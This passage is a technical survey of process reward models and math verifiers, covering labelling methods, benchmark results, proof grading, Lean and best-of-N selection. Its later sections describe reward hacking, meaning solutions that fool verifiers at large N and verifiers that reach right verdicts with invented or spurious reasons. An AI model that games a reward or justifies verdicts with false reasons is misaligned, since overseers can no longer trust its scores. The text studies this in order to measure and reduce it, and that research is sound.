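Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, report the two parts of the PRMBench score separately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 91.5 on correct steps but only 39.4 on faulty ones.

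### Labels without annotators or answers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without step labels or final answers. They supervised it with a language model's own predictions instead.

A program puts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads off the probability that the language model gives to each sign. Suppose the plus sign gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps. The four possible verdicts then have these probabilities:

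- error at step 1: 0.1
- error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108
- no error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162

The method puts about 13 solutions in a single text and scores them together. The earlier marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones, so a consistent set of verdicts gets a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains a reward model to propose the error locations that score highest. After training, the reward model judges each solution alone.

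Rewarding consistency can also favor a useless pattern. If every solution in the text is marked "no error", the language model predicts the same verdict for the next one. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are "no error" or "error at the first step".

The researchers trained the model on PRM800K's solutions with the labels removed. Its F1 averages 48.4 over the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when the same language model scores each solution alone. The trained model still raises many false alarms, accepting only 48% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. The researchers concede that it may locate errors less well than the best supervised models.

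### Labels from changes in the answer's probability

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do use final answers, but avoid the cost of writing continuations. They ask how far a step moves a language model towards the right answer and away from plausible wrong ones:

label score = rise in ln P(right answer) − average rise in ln P(wrong answer)

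A step scores 1.5 if it raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1.0 and lowers that of the wrong answers by 0.5 on average. The researchers normally used four wrong answers sampled from the model. They then rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model on them.

This labelling method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than Monte Carlo labelling. The reward model's average ProcessBench F1 was 34.6, up from 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels on the same 80,000 solutions. About half of the total gain came from GSM8K, while F1 on MATH rose by less than a point.

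Like a Monte Carlo label, the score measures a step's effect on the answer. The false total of 1,000 in the counting problem could raise the probability of the answer 400 and so receive a good label. The method produces this kind of supervision with much less compute, but it still doesn't check whether a step is valid.

### Exact labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli avoided uncertain labels by using problems for which a program can judge every step. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of allowed actions, as in the Tower of Hanoi or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The program tries various actions in each state and labels them by rule:

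| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Works, but is not on a shortest route | 0.75 |
| Lies on a shortest route | 1 |

Templates turn the actions into sentences. This process produces nearly a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems without human annotators or sampling from a language model.

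Adding these puzzles to Math-Shepherd, an older set of Monte Carlo labels, raised the average ProcessBench F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.4 to 44.0. Adding them to PRM800K raised the F1 from 60.6 to 62.9, and further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on them raised its score only from 73.5 to 73.6. Exact puzzle labels therefore seem to help much more when the existing mathematics labels are poor.

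The 60.6 is higher than the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with PRM800K and the same starting network. Pisano and Navigli attribute the gain to replacing classification with regression, which predicts a graded value. But they also kept the neutral labels separate, whereas the earlier model counted neutral steps as correct. The change made their model stricter. On OlympiadBench, it located 48.4% of errors, up from 35.7%, but passed only 56.0% of the sound solutions, down from 87.3%.

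### Combining a few step labels with many final answers

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger supply of final-answer labels. Their model tracks whether the reasoning so far contains an unresolved error. At each step, it estimates a "break" probability, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability, that the step fixes an earlier error:

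P(sound after step) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

Step labels train this probability at individual steps, and final-answer labels train it at the end. In solution D, if the false width has a break probability of 0.9, the chance that the reasoning is sound falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. The model can therefore flag the width and still accept the right answer, so the final-answer label no longer forces it to approve the false step. The repair it predicts is not real, because D never corrects its mistake.

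With a network of 4 billion parameters, the method averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench, while an ordinary process reward model trained on step labels averaged 56.6. Gan and colleagues also removed each kind of label in turn:

| Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 |

Removing the step labels lowers selection performance by almost nothing but lowers error detection by nearly 10 points. Among comparisons within a single design, this is the clearest sign that final-answer labels are enough for choosing solutions but not for finding their errors.

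The same table shows that how training distributes a coarse label over the steps can matter as much as adding better labels. Final-answer labels alone come within about 2 points of step labels alone, but a simpler model that copied each solution's final-answer label onto all its steps averaged 37.6.

Gan's final-answer labels were also unusually clean. They came from AceMath's training set, whose developers had used another reward model to filter out doubtful solutions.

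The signal from the final answer seems to fade quickly as it passes back through the steps. In the trained model, a change in the probability before a step typically changed the probability after it by about a tenth as much. The signal still helped, since blocking it from reaching earlier steps during training lowered the ProcessBench average by 4 points.

### Which gains hold on olympiad-level problems

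The ProcessBench average can hide a method that improves mainly on easy problems. On the two hardest parts, the F1 scores changed as follows:

| Change in supervision | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scoring each solution alone → unsupervised reward model | 29.4 → 42.7 | 26.6 → 39.8 |
| Monte Carlo labels → contrastive labels | 17.9 → 24.5 | 18.9 → 24.8 |
| Math-Shepherd → with planning problems added | 13.5 → 31.1 | 7.6 → 23.2 |
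| PRM800K → with planning problems added | 52.0 → 52.4 | 53.2 → 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B → with further training on planning problems | 67.5 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 66.5 |
| Step labels only → state propagation with final answers added | 48.5 → 60.9 | 47.9 → 57.1 |

The gains from unsupervised training and state propagation mostly persist on hard problems. The contrastive labels also help, but the model still finds few errors. Planning problems produce the largest improvement when the original labels are poor, but almost none when they are good.

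The methods in the table start from different networks and use different amounts of data, so only the change within each row is a fair measure of a method. None of the new labelling methods that start from another model reaches the 67.5 and 66.3 that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored in January 2025 with consensus filtering. State propagation comes closest, using a smaller network and far fewer step labels.

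### Pairs that differ by one injected error

Developers could also keep preference pairs but make them more informative. If two solutions are identical except for one mistake, the label "better" can only refer to that mistake. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built such pairs with a method called RISE.

About 75% of the mistakes examined from Qwen2-7B were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. One method targets these slips by having the solver write several solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. The solver then edits its own steps by replacing, swapping or deleting a few symbols. Each edit changes only about ten tokens, and a program discards any pair in which the original and edited versions differ too much. Training combines the edited pairs with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions.

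The pairs train the solver directly through DPO. When two versions are nearly identical, this can lower the probability of both, so the method adds a second loss that protects the probability of the correct version. An ordinary reward model trained on such pairs instead gets weak updates, which NormBT tries to correct.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. An earlier method that used GPT-4 to find the wrong steps reached 55.8% on MATH from the same starting model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the two larger models tested stayed at 4 and 7 right answers with RISE. The researchers suggest that the models fail these problems for reasons other than small slips.

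The edited pairs can contain wrong labels too. Xu and colleagues assume that almost any change to the mathematics makes a correct step wrong, but swapping the two numbers in 3 + 4 leaves the sum unchanged.

RISE is only indirect evidence about reward models. It shows that solvers can learn to make fewer slips from pairs that isolate those slips, but the researchers did not test whether the trained models could find a slip in someone else's solution. The experiment by Agrawal and colleagues provides more direct evidence because it trained a process reward model on pairs of steps, but the two steps in a pair could differ by much more than a single symbol.

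## Does written reasoning or a proof checker find the errors that a score misses?

Better labels can improve error detection, and so can spending more computation on each judgement. A reward model that outputs only a score runs the text through its layers once, so it has to check a claim such as cos θ = cos(180° − θ) within that pass. It can't try a value, write down the result and use it in the next calculation. Process reward models have the same limit, since their step scores also come from a single pass.

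A generative reward model writes out its reasoning, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore do far more calculations in sequence than the network has layers. QwQ-32B-Preview caught the cosine error this way, by evaluating both sides of the identity at 30°.

The first strong evidence came in December 2024, when Zheng and colleagues prompted language models to critique ProcessBench solutions step by step. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, reached an average F1 of 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. The gap was 14 points on GSM8K and 29 on Omni-MATH, so the longer reasoning seems to have helped most on hard problems.

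A model can write out its reasoning and still check a solution badly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same prompt and scored 5.1. A month later, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3, well above GPT-4o, without writing any reasoning, so training on good step labels can make up for much of the lack of written reasoning.

### Errors in long reasoning

Models like o1-mini also produce much longer reasoning, which is harder to check. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DeltaBench from 1,236 such pieces of reasoning, 562 of them mathematical. The 1,236 pieces average about 4,400 tokens, and the researchers divided each into sections, 16 on average. The checking model must identify every section that contains an error.

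F1 here is the usual combination of recall, the share of wrong sections that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged sections that are wrong. The scores are not comparable with those on ProcessBench.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
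| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

o1-mini, the best model on ProcessBench, is the worst of these six on DeltaBench. DeltaBench's other subjects don't explain this, because on mathematics alone o1-mini scored 16.7 and GPT-4-turbo 37.6. The task may be part of the reason. Long reasoning contains false starts that the solver later abandons, and a checker looking for the first serious mistake doesn't need to list them all.

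The language models did worse as the reasoning got longer, while the process reward models, which score one section at a time, performed about the same at all lengths. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

For process reward models, the researchers flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the data set's average. They also tried ranking the sections within each solution. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest contained an error 49% of the time, compared with 35% for sections below the shared cut-off. Ranking within a solution avoids errors caused by scores running higher on some problems than on others, but flagging fewer sections also tends to raise precision by itself.

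### Finding the first error in olympiad solutions

By late 2025, language models could write serious attempts at olympiad problems, so the solutions in ProcessBench, which came from 2024 models, no longer resembled the work that needed checking. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it relied on a result that the solver had not justified or had applied incorrectly.

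The benchmark uses the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench. The table shows how well models located the first error, and how well they judged whether a solution contained any error at all:

| Model | First error | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.5 | 28.2 |

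Whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B finds errors better than critics that write out their reasoning depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark where most problems require an argument and not just a number, its F1 for locating the first error is 41 points lower than on ProcessBench, and GPT-5 scores almost twice as high as it does. The Qwen model was trained on problems with checkable answers, which prepared it poorly for these problems.

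Pandit and colleagues say the Qwen model's score of 37.3 is well below random guessing. Their baseline of 50 assumes that a guesser would name the right step in half of the flawed solutions. Solutions have about nine steps each, so a guesser would name the right one much less often.

The weak models fail by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B passed about 98% of sound solutions and located the first error in about 1% of flawed ones, as calculated from its F1 and published average accuracy. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error in about 52% of flawed solutions, but it also reported an error in about 48% of sound ones.

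Prompting Gemini to judge every step, and taking the first one it rejected, raised its score for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but some weaker models got worse.

A checker can miss a small gap in an argument. In a solution to a problem from the 2023 olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The checker, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

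The study also tested whether longer checks are better, using OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have settings for how much they reason. Raising the setting from low to high increased the F1 for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6 for the 120-billion-parameter model and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the 20-billion-parameter model. A majority vote among up to 16 short checks by the smaller model gave no meaningful gain. This supports the idea that written reasoning helps because each calculation can build on the last, which isn't possible across separate short checks.

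### Proof grading in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, written by language models. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. First-error labelling, by contrast, can stop at a harmless slip in notation and miss a more serious failure after it.

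The results show how often each model made the two possible mistakes. The last column counts a rejection only if another language model judged that the model's explanation also agreed with the experts'. That judge agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
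| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejects a sound proof but accepts most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 is much stricter and rejects a fifth of the sound proofs. If half of all proofs were sound, about 75% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be sound, compared with about 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

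GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but gave a valid reason for rejecting only 55.1% of them. Its explanation was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

These rates are for difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy to judge. The models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, and models released since July 2026 may do better on the difficult ones.

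The researchers also trained their own verifier, which judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are positive. If one reading notices a certain flaw 30% of the time, eight independent readings would all miss it only 6% of the time. But if each reading rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, the verifier would reject that proof 34% of the time. Readings by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice. On held-out proofs, the verifier's verdicts reached an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's.

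Olympiad graders give partial credit, which is even harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to lower the mark, out of seven, by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their marks matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

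Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large differences are penalised more heavily. None of the 20 language models agreed with the expert marks that closely. The set is small, but its design gives more control over the type of error than earlier collections such as IMO-GradingBench, whose solutions contain whatever mistakes the solvers happened to make.

To improve the grades, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair each argument was, and a program allocated further ratings to the marks still in contention. This method's agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, the best earlier method.

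Stricter grading procedures aren't always more accurate overall. The grading pipeline for research-level mathematics in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reduced false acceptances of natural-language proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also rejected valid proofs more often, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. For proofs that use computer algebra or Lean code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

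Cost also limits the use of strong judges. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark of proofs. The researchers accepted the Open Proof Corpus's finding that leading language models judge proofs well, but could not afford to use them at the benchmark's scale. The cheaper judges they tried were too inaccurate or favoured certain solvers, so they used problems with final answers instead.

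### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own criticisms

A verifier that gives the right verdict for an invented reason is little help to someone trying to fix the proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train verifiers to avoid this.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model attempt them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall but with small errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. Its reward depends on how far this is from the expert's score s:

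reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. For example, solution E to the rectangle problem finds a wrong width of 8 but then uses the correct formula for the area. A verifier that calls the area formula wrong and gives a score of 0 would earn the full reward.

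Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its own score multiplies the verifier's reward:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's score

The invented criticism of solution E would now earn 0 if the meta-verifier flagged it as invented. An analysis that found the false width but gave the solution a score of 0.5 would earn 0.5, so it would now earn more than an analysis that gave the exact score for a false reason.

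With this change, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward, some of the rise may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier rather than better criticism.

Once the verifier was good enough, it helped to label new proofs. A program collects many analyses of a proof and has the meta-verifier check each reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

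Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the procedure can label proofs more accurately than a single reading by the verifier. However, a fault that the verifier never finds can't be checked, so the proof gets a score of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it generated 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed every check. If the checks were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound proof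 would fail at least one of them 47% of the time, so the verifier must raise very few false alarms on proofs like these.

Self-assessment is less reliable without this training. Shao and colleagues found that a solver asked to write and evaluate a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own reasoning than on other models'. GPT-5 did not show the same weakness in Hard2Verify, where it missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions rather than its own.

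### RightDiff and the differences that matter

A generative reward model can also learn from preference pairs, but a reward for choosing the better solution has the same flaw as a reward for the right score. The model can pick the winner because it is longer and then write a respectable explanation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a model to base its choice on the differences that should decide it. Its judgement has four parts:

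1. It lists the differences between the two responses, quoting the relevant words, and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are normally immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs these results and picks a winner.

For the cosine solution and a corrected copy, the first part should quote the formula with 180° from one and with 360° from the other. An ordinary reward model represents the two texts almost identically, but a written list of differences shows the one number that changed.

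A large language model wrote the training examples. It wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so it could not easily invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. Chen and colleagues discarded examples in which the final choice disagreed with the original label. They trained on 50,000 of the rest, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model judged inconsistently.

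In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of two terms. The first is 1 if the model picks the right winner and 0 if it picks the wrong one. The second measures how many points from a reference list the model found. If the list has four points and the model makes six claims, only the first four claims count, and each can match at most one point. Two matches with scores of 1.0 and 0.6 give a second term of 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. The model therefore gains nothing from listing dozens of differences or from making one vague claim that fits everything.

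The researchers measured how often the model chose correctly without citing evidence from the reference list, which they call spurious correctness:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Examples, then reward for the right winner only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Examples, then the full RightDiff reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

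Rewarding only the choice raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style can mislead. It also nearly doubled spurious correctness, so a reward model that writes out its reasoning can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. However, a language model wrote the reference lists of reasons, and a valid reason missing from a list would count as spurious.

RightDiff's results are less impressive in mathematics. Its 8-billion-parameter model scores 75.9 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, compared with 86.4 for JudgeLRM, which is built on the same network, and 83.9 for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Chen and colleagues say their model surpasses all open-source reward models on average across the two benchmarks, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, whose listed RM-Bench score of 96 is 20 points higher. They also did not test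 whether RightDiff can identify the first error in a solution. RightDiff needs a second solution for comparison, which a person checking a single proof doesn't have.

### What Lean settles

Lean avoids these uncertainties about a judge's reasons. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, and any proof that passes is correct, however strange or unpersuasive it looks.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement being proved, and the kernel has no access to the original problem. A solver that misread the counting problem, as in solutions 6 and 7, could state in Lean that 599 positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 2 or 5. That statement is true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but the answer to the problem is 400.

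Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement that looks right. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This makes (3 − 5) + 5 = 5 a theorem about natural numbers, although ordinary arithmetic gives 3.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports errors of this kind in a system that answers questions about data tables. The language model that wrote the formal goals sometimes chose the wrong column or dropped a condition, and the kernel then accepted a valid proof of the wrong goal. On nine leftover failures, a stronger model reduced such errors from four to two. A person or model still has to compare the formal statement with the question, though this is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof.

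Formal checking rules out proofs of false claims if the formal statement matches the original claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks language models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted, and uses a language model to judge whether they claim to have proved them. Lean would reject any proof of these claims.

A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. Lean reports where a proof failed and often what remained to be shown, but it doesn't measure how close the attempt came. The failed proof of n + 0 = n in FormalRewardBench was one command away from success, but Lean rejected it just as it would a hopeless one. A sound written proof can also fail the check after a program translates it into Lean. *FaithSieve* (2026) investigates whether formal checks of individual claims can still help locate the first wrong step in a written proof.

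### Leibniz, a learned reward for Lean proofs

A program that searches for a Lean proof has to choose which of many unfinished attempts to pursue, and a pass-or-fail check gives it little help in choosing. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model called Leibniz to supply a graded score. It reads the current state of a proof and a suggested next piece of reasoning, writes a critique, and scores logic, alignment and clarity in whole numbers from 1 to 5.

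Alignment means that the suggestion applies to the goal. One deliberately bad suggestion is to use the Pythagorean theorem to prove that n × n > 0 for a positive whole number n. The theorem is true but irrelevant to the goal, so the suggestion should get a low alignment score even if it gets a moderate score for logic.

Whole numbers are too coarse for ranking, because many suggestions tie. Leibniz therefore uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the five possible digits:

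score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the score 3 and 0.6 to the score 4, it writes "4", but the score used for ranking is the weighted average, 3.6. Training pulls this average towards the experts' fractional scores.

Ji and colleagues compared methods on a test set of 400 records, measuring how often each ranked a correct suggestion above a flawed one for the same goal:

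| Method | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training | 72.4% |
| Written critique, whole-number score | 78.5% |
| Bare score, no critique | 81.2% |
| Leibniz: written critique, averaged score | 84.6% |

The last three start from the same small network. A written critique with a whole-number score ranked suggestions less accurately than a bare score, and Leibniz ranked them more accurately than the bare score only when it used the probabilities behind the digit. The bare-score model also predicted the experts' scores slightly more closely. At this size, writing out the assessment seems to help people see why a suggestion failed more than it helps the model rank suggestions.

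Ji and colleagues stress that the score does not replace Lean's kernel, and they have not yet used Leibniz in a search for complete proofs.

### Generate, rank, verify

A system can combine a fallible score that takes little compute with a reliable check that takes a lot. A solver generates candidates, the reward model ranks them, and the checker tests the highest-ranked ones until one passes. A ranking mistake then requires extra checks but does not lead the system to accept a wrong solution.

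Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a candidate solution is worth checking. Suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of resources and checking one takes 10. Suppose also that one candidate in ten gets a high score, and that half of the high-scoring candidates pass the check, compared with 1% of the rest.

- **Checking every candidate:** each costs 11 units and passes 5.9% of the time, so a success costs about 186 units on average.
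- **Checking only the high scorers:** finding one takes ten candidates, or 10 units, and checking it costs another 10. Half pass, so a success costs 40 units.

If the chances of passing are known, the best policy is to check a candidate when its chance exceeds a threshold τ, which satisfies

check cost × average of max(chance of passing − τ, 0) = τ × generation cost

The average is over all candidates. In the example, τ is 0.25, and dividing the check cost by τ again gives an expected cost of 40.

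In practice nobody knows these chances, and they vary from problem to problem. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, works in rounds, each with about twice the budget of the last. In each round it adds new candidates to the unchecked ones, ranks them all and checks the top ones. ADAP uses only the order of scores within a problem, so adding a constant to all of a problem's scores doesn't affect how well it works, even if the constant differs between problems.

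ADAP assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Under that assumption, its expected cost is at most 154 times the best possible. This bound is loose, but it holds for any distribution of scores. No method can guarantee a fixed bound like this without some assumption about how scores relate to success.

In the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 60 problems from a high-school competition, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored its solutions. The researchers kept the 27 problems for which at least one of 512 attempts was right. ADAP found a right answer every time, using about a third as much computation as the smallest fixed plan that also always succeeded. With the same average computation as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of trials.

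The experiment also shows that the ranking can place many wrong solutions above a correct one on hard problems. ADAP checked an average of 155 of the 274 candidates it generated per problem. Even with the smallest budget that would have succeeded in each trial, chosen in hindsight, finding a correct solution took 46 checks on average, so about 45 wrong solutions ranked above the first correct one. A few very hard problems may account for much of this average.

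This experiment compared each solution's final answer with the published one, so it would accept a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning. A Lean checker would accept only proofs, but the solver would have to write them formally, and a problem would count as unsolved until one passed.

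## What happens when solutions are selected or trained to score high?

A reward model that misses a few errors may do little harm when it is used to pick the best of eight solutions. The harm can grow when a program picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of solutions, or trains a solver to write solutions that score high. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure levels off or falls.

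Suppose a solver gets a problem right 20% of the time. The reward model scores 99% of the wrong solutions below every right one, but it overlooks the errors in the other 1% and scores them above every right one. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 99%. These deceptive solutions make up 0.8% of everything the solver writes. Best-of-N picks a right solution only if the sample contains at least one right solution and no deceptive ones:

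P(pick is right) = 0.992ᴺ − 0.792ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the sample contains no deceptive solution. The second term removes the cases where it also contains no right solution.

| Samples (N) | At least one right solution | At least one deceptive solution | Pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 6% | 78% |
| 15 | 96% | 11% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% | 45% |
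| 400 | 100% | 96% | 4% |

With eight samples, the main risk is that none is correct. A sample of 400 contains about 80 correct solutions and three deceptive ones, and one deceptive solution is enough to make the reward model select a wrong solution.

Overlooking errors doesn't always cause such a collapse. The deceptive solutions might only tie with the right ones, as they would if the reward model gave a plain yes or no. For that case, Agrawal and colleagues derive a formula for best-of-N accuracy, which levels off for large N at

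p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Here p is the share of solutions that are right, α is the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts, and β is the share of right solutions that it rejects. With p = 0.2, α = 0.01 and β = 0, accuracy levels off at 96% if the accepted wrong solutions tie with the right ones, but falls to nearly zero if they score higher.

A subtle error leaves a solution's text almost unchanged, so a reward model that misses it should give the solution about the same score as a corrected copy. Whether the flawed solution outscores correct solutions depends on other features, such as its length or how it explains each step.

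### Best-of-N with hundreds of samples

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose as their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The verifier was a classifier, so the effect does not require a comparison loss.

They also found that letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer partly helps. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. In the invented example, the top 30 of 400 solutions would include about 27 right ones and three deceptive ones, so the right answer would win.

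Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall with a newer solver, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a general-purpose reward model called OASST. They increased N from 1 to 512:

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |

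In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model scored an incorrect solution highest out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's. The solution correctly finds that David does 100 pounds, but it then takes Raymond's amount to be half of David's instead of half of Sarah's. This gives a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. Yu and colleagues attribute the solution's high score to its detailed, step-by-step style.

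The penalty in the table lowers the scores of unusual solutions. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical solutions from the same solver. The network predicts poorly when a solution is unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. On both tests, at N = 512, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical solution worked better than choosing the one with the highest reward.

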